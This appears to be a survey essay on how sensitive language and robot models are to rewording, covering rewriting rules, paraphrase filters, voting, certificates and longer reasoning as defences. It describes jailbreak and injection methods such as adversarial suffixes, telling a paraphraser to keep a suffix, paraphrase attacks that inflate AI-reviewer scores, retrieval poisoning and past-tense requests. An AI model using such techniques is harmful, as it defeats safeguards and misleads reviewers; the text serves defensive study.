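The rules raised success by 16% to 27% relative to no rewriting, depending on the instructions and the rewriting model. This gain of 4 to 6 percentage points closed roughly half the gap to the success rate on the benchmark's own instructions. Much like the neutral rewriter, free rewriting helped somewhat with ordinary instructions and lowered success on the benchmark's own, although the latter result is based on only twelve instructions. All these figures are averages over phrasings, so they don't show how much the worst phrasing of each task improved.

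The gains are more impressive because π0 had already been fine-tuned on reworded instructions, a training-time defence, and the rules corrected some of the errors that remained. CoVer, which compares 40 combinations of phrasing and action at every step, did worse than leaving the instruction unchanged.

In tests of π0.5 on a different set of simulated tasks, new rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on familiar tasks and made no difference on unfamiliar ones. Much of the improvement may come from replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove", which raised success by 45 points on about nine instructions. If all nine were among the 100 instructions for familiar tasks, this replacement would account for about 4 of the 4.2 points gained.

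Rewriting rules can only help where the same word hurts performance in many tasks. Adding "purple" to an instruction about an eggplant raised the robot model π0's success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another, so no fixed rule about colour suits both. Rules seem even less likely to help chat models, which receive a far wider range of requests. Cao and colleagues also found no feature that identifies the wordings that chat models handle badly. It is unclear whether the robot results would hold outside simulation.

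### Rewriting as a filter on an attacker's text

Rewriting the input can destroy wording that an attacker has tuned. Jain and colleagues tested this in 2023 on harmful requests with gibberish suffixes. An automated search had tuned each 20-token suffix over 500 steps. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the whole prompt before it reached the target model, and usually dropped the suffix.

| Target model | Attack success with suffix (%) | With suffix, after paraphrasing (%) | Without suffix (%) |
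|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing the input reduced the rate at which Vicuna and Guanaco fulfilled attack prompts to about the rate for the plain requests. Alpaca fulfils almost every plain request, so paraphrasing could restore little protection. Alpaca improved slightly because GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt. Paraphrasing also lowered the scores of answers to harmless instructions by 10% to 15%.

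Adversarial suffixes are easy to disrupt because they depend on exact characters. According to *SmoothLLM* (2023), inserting random characters equal to 10% of a suffix's length, or altering a continuous stretch of that size, cuts attack success to below 1%. In the neutral rewriter model, the attacker has found one of the rare wordings on which the language model fails, and a random rewrite almost always produces a wording on which it doesn't.

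That reasoning assumes the attacker can't influence what the rewriter produces. With access to a paraphraser's weights, Jain and colleagues found a text that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes an easier method, which is to include an instruction telling the paraphraser to leave the suffix unchanged. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each rewritten attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05 and ten attempts, that is about 40%.

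Fluent attacks are a more relevant test than gibberish suffixes, which are not paraphrases. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, used a model to reword the abstracts of rejected papers to get higher scores from AI reviewers. Over 32 rounds, the model generated eight versions at a time, with the scores of earlier versions as feedback. On a scale of 0 to 10, papers in the format of one machine-learning conference averaged 4.2 originally, 4.6 after ordinary paraphrasing and up to 6.4 after the attack. Human annotators judged that the attack preserved the abstracts' meaning about as well as ordinary paraphrasing did.

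Paraphrasing the tuned abstract again before review undid part of the increase. Paraphrasing other paragraphs at random, as a defender might who doesn't know where the tuned text is, helped less. The defence probably worked only partly because the search found some advantages that depend on one reviewer's quirks and others that carry over to different reviewers. When a different model reviewed the tuned papers, between a third and three-fifths of the gain remained, and this part may also survive a paraphrase more easily.

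An attacker who expects paraphrasing can prepare for it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) examines attacks on systems that look up documents before answering. The attacker plants a document and tunes its text so that a particular query retrieves it. Paraphrasing the user's query typically reduced the planted text's appearances in the top five results by less than 10%. When the attacker tuned the text on several paraphrases of the query, it appeared at least as often as before.

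Tests on classifiers show more clearly which attacks a paraphrase can undo. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B when they were used to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. In the main attack, one model explains why the classifier flagged a text, and others use the explanation to reword the text until the classifier no longer flags it. A second attack appends a false answer and a command to ignore the task. As a defence, GPT-4o paraphrased the successful attacks and the classifier tried again. The table gives the share it then classified correctly. The first results column covers both classifiers and a simpler version of the rewording attack, and the second covers Llama-3-70B only.

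| Task | Reworded texts corrected (%) | Appended commands corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 16–40 | 54 |
| Spam, second dataset | 14–27 | 89 |
| Hate speech | 0–4 | 9 |
| Toxic comments | 1–8 | 36 |
| Fake news | 0–10 | 55 |

Paraphrasing did better against appended commands than against reworded texts on every task, probably because a rewriter can garble or drop a command without changing the rest of the text. The highest figure for reworded texts, 40%, comes from only 25 messages. Sultana and colleagues attribute the poor results on hateful and toxic text to the paraphraser's training. The attack works by making the language milder, and a model trained to avoid offensive language makes it milder still.

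Some of these attacks may also have changed the meaning of the text. One rewording of a hateful tweet replaced a slur with "this person", and one false claim that a politician was "responsible for" a loan guarantee became a claim that he "supported" it. Paraphrasing the input again cannot restore what the attack removed, and the classifier's new label may be correct for the milder text.

A faithful paraphrase removes little from a harmful request that is already in ordinary language. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) used an open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to paraphrase 300 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours. The attack success rate fell from 34.0% to 31.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, a drop that could be due to chance, and from 21.7% to 13.7% on Llama-3.1-8B.

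The fall in Llama's rate is probably real, but paraphrasing may have caused little of it. The researchers also tried three defences that add escape characters or a fake finished reply to the prompt. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that these have nothing to act on in a direct request, yet they lowered Llama's rate to between 12.3% and 16.3%. Almost any change to the prompt seems to have made this model refuse more often. The attack that puts a harmful request in the past tense should be similarly hard to filter out, since a rewriter that preserves the meaning will usually preserve the tense.

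## Does answering several wordings and combining the results help?

Running the model on several wordings of a prompt and combining the results should make one bad wording matter less. A rewriter only replaces one wording with another, so the answer still depends on a single wording.

### Ways to combine

One method combines the model's predictions token by token. Let X be the set of wordings and yᵢ the i-th token of the answer. Cao and colleagues use this rule:

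P(yᵢ | X, earlier tokens) = the mean over x in X of P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

The software runs the model on every wording, averages the probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to every wording and repeats. Suppose three wordings of the spam question give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.63, so the answer is probably "yes", although the third wording alone would probably have produced "no". This method suits long answers less well, because two wordings may lead to different but equally good openings, and the model has to continue from the same opening for every wording.

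Majority voting needs only the finished answers. In self-consistency, the best-known form, the model samples several chains of reasoning from one prompt and the system returns the most common final answer. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that the calls to the model can also use different wordings. Voting works when answers are short enough to match exactly, such as a number or the letter of an option.

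When the answers are free text, a model can compare them. Universal self-consistency puts all the drafts into one prompt and has the model choose the one most consistent with the rest. *PoTRE* (2026) describes a similar step for finance questions, where a model reads up to 16 drafts and states the most common answer. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) reports that universal self-consistency gained little from extra drafts.

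In mixture-of-agents, several models each write a draft, the models in the next layer read all the drafts and write new ones, and a final model writes the answer. The method is meant to combine different models, but each first-layer model could also receive a different wording of the question. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu) uses voting for closed questions and a model-written summary for open ones, but it defends against altered images, not rewording. Any method that asks a model to choose or summarise has to show it some wording of the question, so the last step can also be sensitive to wording.

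Some outputs are neither short answers nor text. A robot's movement is a list of numbers, and the mean of two grasps from opposite sides of an object is a collision. A system can instead choose the medoid, which is the output closest to all the others:

medoid = the output aₖ with the smallest sum of distances d(aₖ, aⱼ) to the other outputs aⱼ

The medoid is always an output the model produced. If the distance is 0 for identical answers and 1 for different ones, the medoid is the most common answer.

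A system can also overrule the majority when it has reason to prefer another answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separates changes that correct a wrong answer from those that spoil a right one. The effect on accuracy depends only on the difference between the numbers of each. In its tests on competition mathematics, overriding the vote with another model's answer could help a weaker model, but the comparisons did not establish any advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

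### Equal scores in a benchmark

Cao and colleagues took the vote across all the wordings of a request, so the worst, average and best scores after voting are necessarily equal. Voting raised Llama-2-70b-chat's worst-case win rate by 22 points, but its average by only 2.

A system that ignored the user's wording and always answered the benchmark's original one would also score the same on every wording. Its worst-case win-rate would have been higher than voting's for all three Llama-2 models (32.23% against 31.36% for the 70B version, and 27.48% against 17.26% for the 13B). So the large gain in worst-case performance comes mostly from giving every wording the same answer, and doesn't show that combining wordings produces better answers.

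A deployed system receives one wording w and has to generate the set X(w) from it, so a user who words the same request differently gets a different set and possibly a different answer. Generating more wordings reduces the part of this difference that comes from random sampling, but not the rest, which comes from features the paraphraser copies from the input. For example, if a robot model fails on "hot plate" and the paraphraser keeps the names of objects, every wording in the set will contain "hot plate".

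Cao and colleagues recommend paraphrasing a user's poor prompt and then voting on the answers, but they tested voting only on the benchmark's fixed set.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose a system answers five wordings of a question and takes a majority vote. Each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and there is only one possible wrong answer. The vote is right if at least three of the five answers are:

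P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.7: 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

For p = 0.4: 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 ≈ 0.32

Majority voting across several wordings helps on questions the model gets right in most wordings and hurts on those it mostly gets wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win without getting more than half the votes. Chen and colleagues show that, as the number of votes grows, the result depends on whether the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, five votes pick the right answer about 51% of the time, with ties broken at random. Voting does most harm when the different wordings lead the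 model to the same mistake.

Adding votes can first raise and then lower accuracy on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, again with only one possible wrong answer. Accuracy is 65.0% with one vote, 66.2% with three and 65.4% with five, and it falls towards 50% as more votes are added. It falls because accuracy on the easy questions is soon close to 100% and can rise little further, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps dropping. Chen and colleagues found this pattern with GPT-3.5 on several benchmarks, including one of school physics.

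The same arithmetic applies to the wordings that a deployed system generates. Suppose the model is right on 70% of all wordings of a question, but on only 30% of those with a certain feature. If a user's phrasing has that feature and the paraphraser keeps it, a vote over five paraphrases lowers the user's chance of a right answer from 30% to 16%. Voting can therefore raise average accuracy while reducing accuracy in the worst case.

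### What correlated errors do

The 84% figure holds only if the five answers are independent. If the five wordings always succeed or fail together, the chance of a right answer stays at 70%. Real paraphrases fall between these cases because they share the question's difficulty and often some of its words.

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, works out how much this matters for yes-or-no decisions. If the model answers a question correctly with probability q, a vote of three changes that probability by:

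gain = q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

Two models that are both 70% accurate can gain different amounts from voting. If each of a model's answers has an independent 70% chance of being right, a majority vote over three answers raises its accuracy by 8.4 points. If a model always gets the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong, voting changes nothing. Two answers per question are enough to tell these models apart, which average accuracy can't do, because the first model's answers disagree on 42% of questions and the second model's never disagree.

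Liu proves that a vote of three answers can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two answers disagree. A developer could therefore start by running two random wordings of each test question. If the answers disagree on 2% of questions, a vote of three would raise accuracy by at most one percentage point. The bound assumes that each call draws its wording independently from the same pool.

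One of Liu's experiments used a new wording for every call. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, judged whether a sentence answered a question, and a vote over three answers was 4.65 points more accurate than a single answer. The sampling temperature was very high, at 2, so much of the gain may have come from removing randomness that the temperature had added. In another test, with Llama 3.1-8B, the gain from a vote over five answers was −0.06 points at a temperature of 0.2 and 2.57 points at a temperature of 2, but single answers were less accurate at the higher temperature.

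Testing whether different wordings help requires comparing a vote over wordings with an equally large vote over samples from one wording. Cao and colleagues did not make this comparison. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that, in four settings with small models, none of the more elaborate methods tested, such as having a model criticise its own answers, outperformed repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

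### Agreement across wordings and agreement across samples

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison with robot models in simulation. It mainly tested OpenVLA, whose developers had fine-tuned each released version on just ten instructions, one fixed sentence per task. A language model wrote paraphrases of each instruction, and a second model checked that they meant the same thing. At every step, the robot model proposed an action for each wording, and the system carried out the medoid, the action closest overall to the others. The table gives success rates over 250 attempts from the same starting positions.

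| Source of the robot's actions | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Training instruction | 85.6 |
| Medoid of four samples from the training instruction | 86.4 |
| One paraphrase, kept for the whole attempt | 47.6 |
| Medoid of three paraphrases | 53.2 |
| Whichever of three paraphrases gave the most confident action | 57.6 |
| Medoid of four samples from one paraphrase | 58.0 |
| Random choice at each step among the training instruction and three paraphrases | 66.4 |
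| Medoid of the training instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8 |

A real user's wording would rarely match the training instruction, so the rows without it are the closest to deployment. The medoid of three paraphrases scored 5.6 points higher than a single paraphrase, but this difference could be due to chance. The improvement was clearer for the medoid of four samples from one paraphrase, which scored 10.4 points higher than the same paraphrase without sampling. Both methods still scored about 30 points below the training instruction.

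To explain this, Li and colleagues split each proposed action aₖ into the correct action a*, a bias bₖ that comes from the wording, and random noise εₖ that averages zero:

aₖ = a* + bₖ + εₖ

If a system averages K such actions and their noise is independent, then:

expected squared error = ‖mean of the bₖ‖² + (sum of the expected ‖εₖ‖²) / K²

When all K actions are sampled from one wording, they share the same bias, so averaging shrinks the noise term in proportion to 1/K but doesn't change the bias. When the actions come from different wordings, the average of their biases replaces the bias of the original wording. This helps only if the other wordings' biases are no larger or cancel out. The formula describes the mean, not the medoid, but the medoid is chosen from the same actions and has the same problem.

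For OpenVLA, the paraphrases had much larger biases than the training instruction, and these biases did not cancel out. When the training instruction was among the four wordings, the medoid was the training instruction's action on 28% of steps, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Choosing the action with the highest model confidence selected it on 37%. Agreement with the other wordings was therefore almost useless for identifying the best action.

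Agreement across samples measures how consistently the model answers one wording. Agreement across wordings also depends on how much the wording affects the answer. A model can give the same wrong answer every time to one wording and the right answer every time to another, and repeatedly sampling answers to the first would not reveal the error.

The choice of baseline can also change an experiment's conclusion. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines tests of whether a deliberate change to a prompt affects a model's output. Of 14 effects that were significant against a baseline of repeated samples, 12 were not significant against a baseline of paraphrases. The two tests also used different statistics, so the baseline may not explain all of the difference.

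OpenVLA is an extreme case because it had learned only one sentence per task. A stronger version, OpenVLA-OFT, lost 10.4 points to a paraphrase on tasks where only the instruction identifies the goal. Using the medoid of three paraphrases recovered 3.6 of those points, though this gain is again uncertain. One of the researchers judged that 32% of the paraphrases changed the task, but the measured loss from a single paraphrase was similar when the team excluded those paraphrases.

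Chat models learn from far more varied wording than OpenVLA, so no single wording should have such an advantage. On RobustAlpacaEval, the original requests gave Llama-2-70b-chat a win-rate of 32.23%, only three points above its average across all wordings. Combining wordings is therefore less likely to seriously harm a chat model. These experiments don't show whether it works better for chat models than sampling repeatedly from the user's own wording.

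### Voting on whether to refuse

A system can also vote on whether to refuse a request. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, developed a method that works in four steps:

1. A model rewrites the prompt several times. It can correct the spelling, change the tense, swap in synonyms, translate, summarise, paraphrase or reformat the text.
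2. The target model answers each version.
3. A judge model labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance.
4. The system takes a majority vote on the labels and returns a random answer from the winning side.

Because the vote is between two labels, it works for answers of any length. Like any other majority vote, it makes an attack more likely to succeed if the attack already gets through on most rewrites. A vote of five lowers a 40% success rate on individual rewrites to 32%, but raises a 70% rate to 84%.

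Ji and colleagues tested the defence with 50 harmful requests and two adaptive attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, run directly against the defended model. PAIR uses a second model to revise the prompt after each refusal, and AutoDAN evolves handwritten attack prompts. The last column of the table shows a version in which a small trained network chooses the rewrites for each prompt.

| Target and attack | No defence (% success) | One paraphrase | Vote over paraphrases | Vote over summaries | Vote over chosen rewrites |
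|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, PAIR | 76 | 70 | 64 | 38 | 34 |
| Vicuna, AutoDAN | 90 | 60 | 66 | 46 | 42 |
| Llama-2, PAIR | 16 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama-2, AutoDAN | 36 | 26 | 28 | 22 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5, PAIR | 52 | 42 | 38 | 26 | 20 |

Voting over paraphrases did about as well as a single paraphrase, given that each request accounts for two percentage points and small differences therefore mean little. Most of the protection came from summarising. Ji and colleagues suggest that a summary can remove the fictional setting that an attack puts around its request. Summarising is therefore a defence against wrapped prompts more than against reworded requests. Summaries also lose details that harmless requests need. The network that selects the edits mostly avoids this by using summaries for attacks and lighter edits, such as spelling correction, for harmless prompts.

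One of the seven rewrites puts every verb in the past tense, which resembles the known attack that turns harmful requests into questions about the past. A randomly chosen rewrite could therefore make an attack more likely to succeed.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested semantic smoothing on six newer open models. They used 100 fluent attack prompts from public sources, including role-play, invented personas and reworded requests, and did not adapt them to the defence. With seven rewrites per prompt, the average attack success rate rose from 13.3% to 16.0%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Four models had refused every prompt before the defence was added. Of the other two, Phi-4 went from 24% to 32% and Granite 4.1 from 56% to 62.5%.

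The seven votes on a prompt tended to be all safe or all unsafe. When errors are fully correlated like this, seven answers carry no more information than one. The rewrites preserved the harmful meaning, so each model treated every version much like the original.

### What a certificate covers

Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change of a specified kind can alter the result. For a text classifier f and an input w, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, define a certified radius d as follows:

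f(w′) = f(w) for every w′ that differs from w in at most d word positions

The guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the words. It covers only whether the label changes, so a wrong label can be certified too.

Many of these certificates rely on voting. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, classify many copies of a text with random synonym substitutions and use the vote counts to prove that no permitted substitution can change the result. The method in *CluCERT* masks some of the words at random, fills the gaps with similar words, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Suppose a text has n words, each copy keeps s of them, and an attacker has changed d. The share of copies that contain at least one changed word among those kept is:

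Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. If all the changed words are masked in a copy, that copy should be the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore shift each label's share of the votes by at most Δ, and the winning label is safe if its lead is greater than 2Δ.

If a text has 20 words and each copy keeps four, one changed word gives Δ = 0.20, so the winner needs a lead of more than 40 percentage points. Two changed words give Δ = 0.37 and require a lead of 74 points. Three give Δ = 0.51 and would require a lead of more than 100 points, so even a unanimous vote could not certify three changes.

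The system also has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of copies. Pratap and colleagues calculate that with the usual 95% confidence interval, even a unanimous vote needs at least six copies to show that the true share is above one half. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 copies per text.

With GPT-3.5, the average certified radius was 1.58 words on film reviews, 3.51 on news stories and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. These figures apply to a version of the text that a model has already cut down to its most important words. Changing the full text could affect which words remain, and the certificate doesn't cover that. The proof also assumes that the words filling the gaps depend only on the words that were kept. But the method looks up synonyms of the masked words, so changing a masked word might still affect the copy.

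Other certificates start from a list of permitted changes. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) give each word a set of synonyms and train small classifiers so that no combination of listed substitutions should change the label. They point out that many certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, which is often unrealistic. *Text-CRS* (2023) drops an earlier assumption that a word is equally likely to be replaced by any of its synonyms. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) covers a wider range of edits, including changes of voice, but only those on a finite list declared in advance.

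Certificates against attacks on refusals depend on where the attacker puts the harmful text. The certificate for *SmoothLLM* assumes that the attack is in a suffix and stops working if enough of its characters change. Erase-and-Check deletes up to a fixed number of tokens from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. It guarantees that adding a short suffix can't make a harmful request harder to detect. Neither guarantee applies to a fluent paraphrase, in which the harmful meaning is spread through the whole request. When Pratap and colleagues ran Erase-and-Check on their fluent prompts, the attack success rate was 13.16% with erasure limits of 10%, 30% and 50% of the text.

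Free paraphrase goes beyond word substitution. "The dog bit the man" has five words and "The man was bitten by the dog" has seven, so they can't be compared position by position. Even when the lengths match, moving a phrase from the end to the beginning can change the word at every position. The paraphrases in RobustAlpacaEval differ from each other by edits equal to about 72% of their length, or roughly 14 edits for a 20-word request, compared with certified radii of one to four words.

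These certificates also protect only a single label, whereas a chat model writes an answer token by token. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which concerns attacks on training data, explains that generated text is harder to certify because changing one token alters the probabilities of all the later ones, and different tokens can express the same meaning. Voting on whether to refuse avoids this problem by reducing each answer to one of two labels. But certifying a model against paraphrases would still require an exact rule for which texts count as paraphrases of a request, and no such rule exists.

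## Does longer reasoning make a model less sensitive to wording?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers usually offer settings for how much working they do. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from OpenAI's o1 models. The prompt contained an instruction to ignore a marked block of text, followed by a request to calculate 66 × 53. An attacker had filled the block with 22 examples that gave 42 as the answer to every multiplication. In its working, the model restated the prompt, repeated the rule about the marked block, raised 42 as a possible answer, rejected it and calculated the product.

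Restating the request could help with paraphrases in particular. If the model restates two wordings of a question in the same words, the rest of its reasoning starts from similar text. But the original wording stays in the prompt and can still affect every later step.

Longer reasoning extends a single run of the model, whereas voting combines answers from independent runs. In a longer run, the model can correct earlier steps, but it can also carry an initial misreading through to the end. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, found that self-consistency and having the model reflect on its answer both improved accuracy more than lengthening the reasoning did. They compared accuracy, so their results don't show which method reduces sensitivity to wording more.

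Faghih and colleagues tested restating without the other steps by having models write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question and then answer it, all in one response. Six of seven models got more questions right, but mainly because they attempted more. GPT-3.5 Turbo's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. At least on a test of recalled facts, restating the question seems to make models answer more often without making them much more accurate.

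### Reworded questions with one right answer

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) has the clearest test of how reasoning length affects performance on reworded questions. Each problem describes a line of people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The reworded version reverses some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles their order. GPT-5.4 answered 200 pairs at each problem length, at four levels of reasoning effort. The "both right" columns, calculated from the published accuracy and agreement, give worst-case performance over the two wordings.

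| Reasoning effort | Same answer, 4 to 1,024 people (%) | Both right (%) | Same answer, 2,048 people (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 69.5 | 60.5 | 47.5 |
| Low | 96.0 | 95.3 | 82.5 | 50.0 |
| Medium | 98.4 | 98.3 | 68.5 | 57.5 |
| High | 99.4 | 99.4 | 67.0 | 63.0 |

With up to 1,024 people, reasoning nearly removed the effect of wording, and most of the improvement came with the lowest setting. However, the model used 50% to 70% more reasoning tokens on the reworded versions than on the originals.

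On problems with 2,048 people, the model at high reasoning effort was 94% accurate on the original wording and 65% accurate on the reworded one. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented these problems, so length may not be the only cause. Agreement between the two wordings is misleading here. It peaked at low effort because the model gave the same wrong answer to both wordings in about a third of pairs. The share of pairs with two right answers rose steadily with effort.

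When reasoning length is capped, rewording a problem can still affect whether the model finishes its answer. With a limit of 24,000 tokens per answer, Qwen3.5-27B gave the same answer to both wordings in 99.9% of the pairs where it finished both. But it often ran out of tokens, especially on the reworded problems. Counting unfinished pairs as disagreements lowers the figure to 75.4%.

These are artificial puzzles with yes-or-no answers. Faghih and colleagues tested paraphrases of ordinary factual and mathematical questions on six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with and without long reasoning. On average, reasoning made the models more accurate and more consistent, but considerable inconsistency remained.

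Kelly and colleagues also varied reasoning effort on their families of prompts, which are related but not strict paraphrases. Their strict measure counts a family as correct only if every answer in it is right. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at its highest setting, and Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 on visual ones, where more reasoning can't recover a detail that the model misread in the picture. Some models' scores hardly changed with effort. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, scored about the same at low effort as at its highest setting.

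Reasoning has little room to improve consistency when models already handle rewording well. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models ten pairs of reworded moral dilemmas. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs, with or without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from ten to nine with reasoning on, but it averaged only 33 reasoning tokens per answer, so this barely tested longer reasoning.

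Training may also determine whether reasoning makes a model more consistent. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning made correct answers more consistent in models trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but less consistent in Gemma 3, which was prompted to reason step by step. These findings are about consistency in general, not specifically about rewording.

### Attacks on reasoning models

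Zaremba and colleagues tested whether reasoning also protects against deliberate attacks. They ran o1-preview and o1-mini with increasing amounts of reasoning and did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied. Most of their attacks were not paraphrases.

| Attack | Does it reword a request? | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Many examples of wrong answers, placed in text the model should ignore | No | Success falls towards zero |
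| Commands planted in a web page | No | Success falls to zero in most settings |
| An attacking model seeks a prompt that breaks a clear rule | Yes, among other tactics | Success falls |
| The same attacking model seeks harmful information | Yes, among other tactics | Little change |
| Past-tense harmful requests, after many examples of compliance | Yes | No clear benefit |

In the arithmetic tests, the attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply the right answer by seven. A little reasoning sometimes made the multiplication attack more successful, probably because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instruction. With enough reasoning, the model followed the original instruction instead.

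Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three settings in between. Attacks found at other settings worked 36% of the time at the lowest setting and 19% at the highest. The testers could use any tactic, including rewording, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rewording.

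An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which left it more open to attack, though o1-preview mostly resisted. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the most reasoning than on those with a typical amount. Zaremba and colleagues describe the model as stuck in unproductive loops. A monitor could flag unusually short or long reasoning.

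### When the rules leave the answer open

When a rule settles a case, more reasoning helps a model apply the rule and makes the right decision more likely. But the rule may leave the case open, and then there is no single decision for the reasoning to reach.

In the OpenAI experiments, the model refused a harmful request to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught. When asked how people had done this in the past, it listed methods such as copying text without attribution and discussed why understanding them helps prevention. The automated grader counted this as a successful attack, but Zaremba and colleagues found nothing illegal in the answer. When the prompt included many examples of compliance, attacks succeeded on up to 25% of past-tense requests, compared with under 5% of the original requests.

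The attacking model exploited the same uncertainty. It usually began by removing any sign of harmful intent, and the grader then judged the answer against the original request. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the attacker's success to a mismatch between the grader and the target model's policies rather than a failure of robustness. This explanation is plausible when the request is for information with both good and bad uses. The mismatch also means that the measured success rate can't separate real failures from acceptable answers.

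When the rules were clear, the same attacking model became less successful as reasoning increased, which supports the explanation based on ambiguity. Someone who rewords a refused request is looking for a version that seems permissible, so paraphrase attacks tend to move requests from clear cases, where reasoning helps, to ambiguous ones. Rewording a mathematics problem does not have this effect, since its answer stays the same.

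Another possibility is that the model has largely decided whether to refuse or comply before its reasoning starts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that, across four models, reasoning left 70% to 97% of these decisions unchanged. Some of the prompts were probably clear enough to need no deliberation. For the rest, wording that changes the initial decision would often change the final one too.

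### Open models and visible reasoning

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea again on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The study controlled the length of reasoning by budget forcing. If a model starts to end its reasoning early, the software adds "Wait" and the model continues. When the reasoning reaches the length limit, the software ends it and prompts the model for a final answer.

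None of the tests used paraphrases. One hid an unrelated instruction in a text that the model had to process, and QwQ-32B ignored it about 35% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and 75% with 16,000. In another, attackers tried to extract a secret from the prompt, and the same model's resistance rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts in these two tests stated the rules explicitly, so the model could apply them as it reasoned. Extra reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, where the models relied on their safety training, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them regardless of reasoning length. Part of the gain in the first two tests may come from a low baseline, since a limit of 100 tokens cuts a reasoning model off before it finishes reasoning.

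The gain reverses if the attacker can read the reasoning and anything harmful in it counts as a failure. Wu and colleagues explain this with the arithmetic of repeated attack attempts. If each token had at least a 0.01% chance of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one harmful token would be at least about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In the hidden-instruction test, the share of cases in which one 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning stayed clean fell from about 90% to below 20%.

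The danger of visible reasoning depends on the attacker's aim. A harmful instruction usually does no damage if it appears only in the reasoning, but a leaked secret or detailed instructions for a crime do damage even if the final answer withholds them. Hiding the reasoning reduces the danger but does not remove it, because contestants in a public competition extracted hidden reasoning from both o1 models. Visible reasoning carries no such risk for someone who has worded a harmless question awkwardly.

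### Does robust training make reasoning more useful?

In the OpenAI experiments, longer reasoning helped less against altered images. Attacks using images altered to fool other models succeeded 46% of the time against a version of o1 that accepts images, and 39% of the time at its highest level of reasoning. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is because a model must interpret an input properly before it can apply a rule to it. Extra computation should therefore help more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. Adversarial training increases this resemblance, so models already trained to be robust should gain the most.

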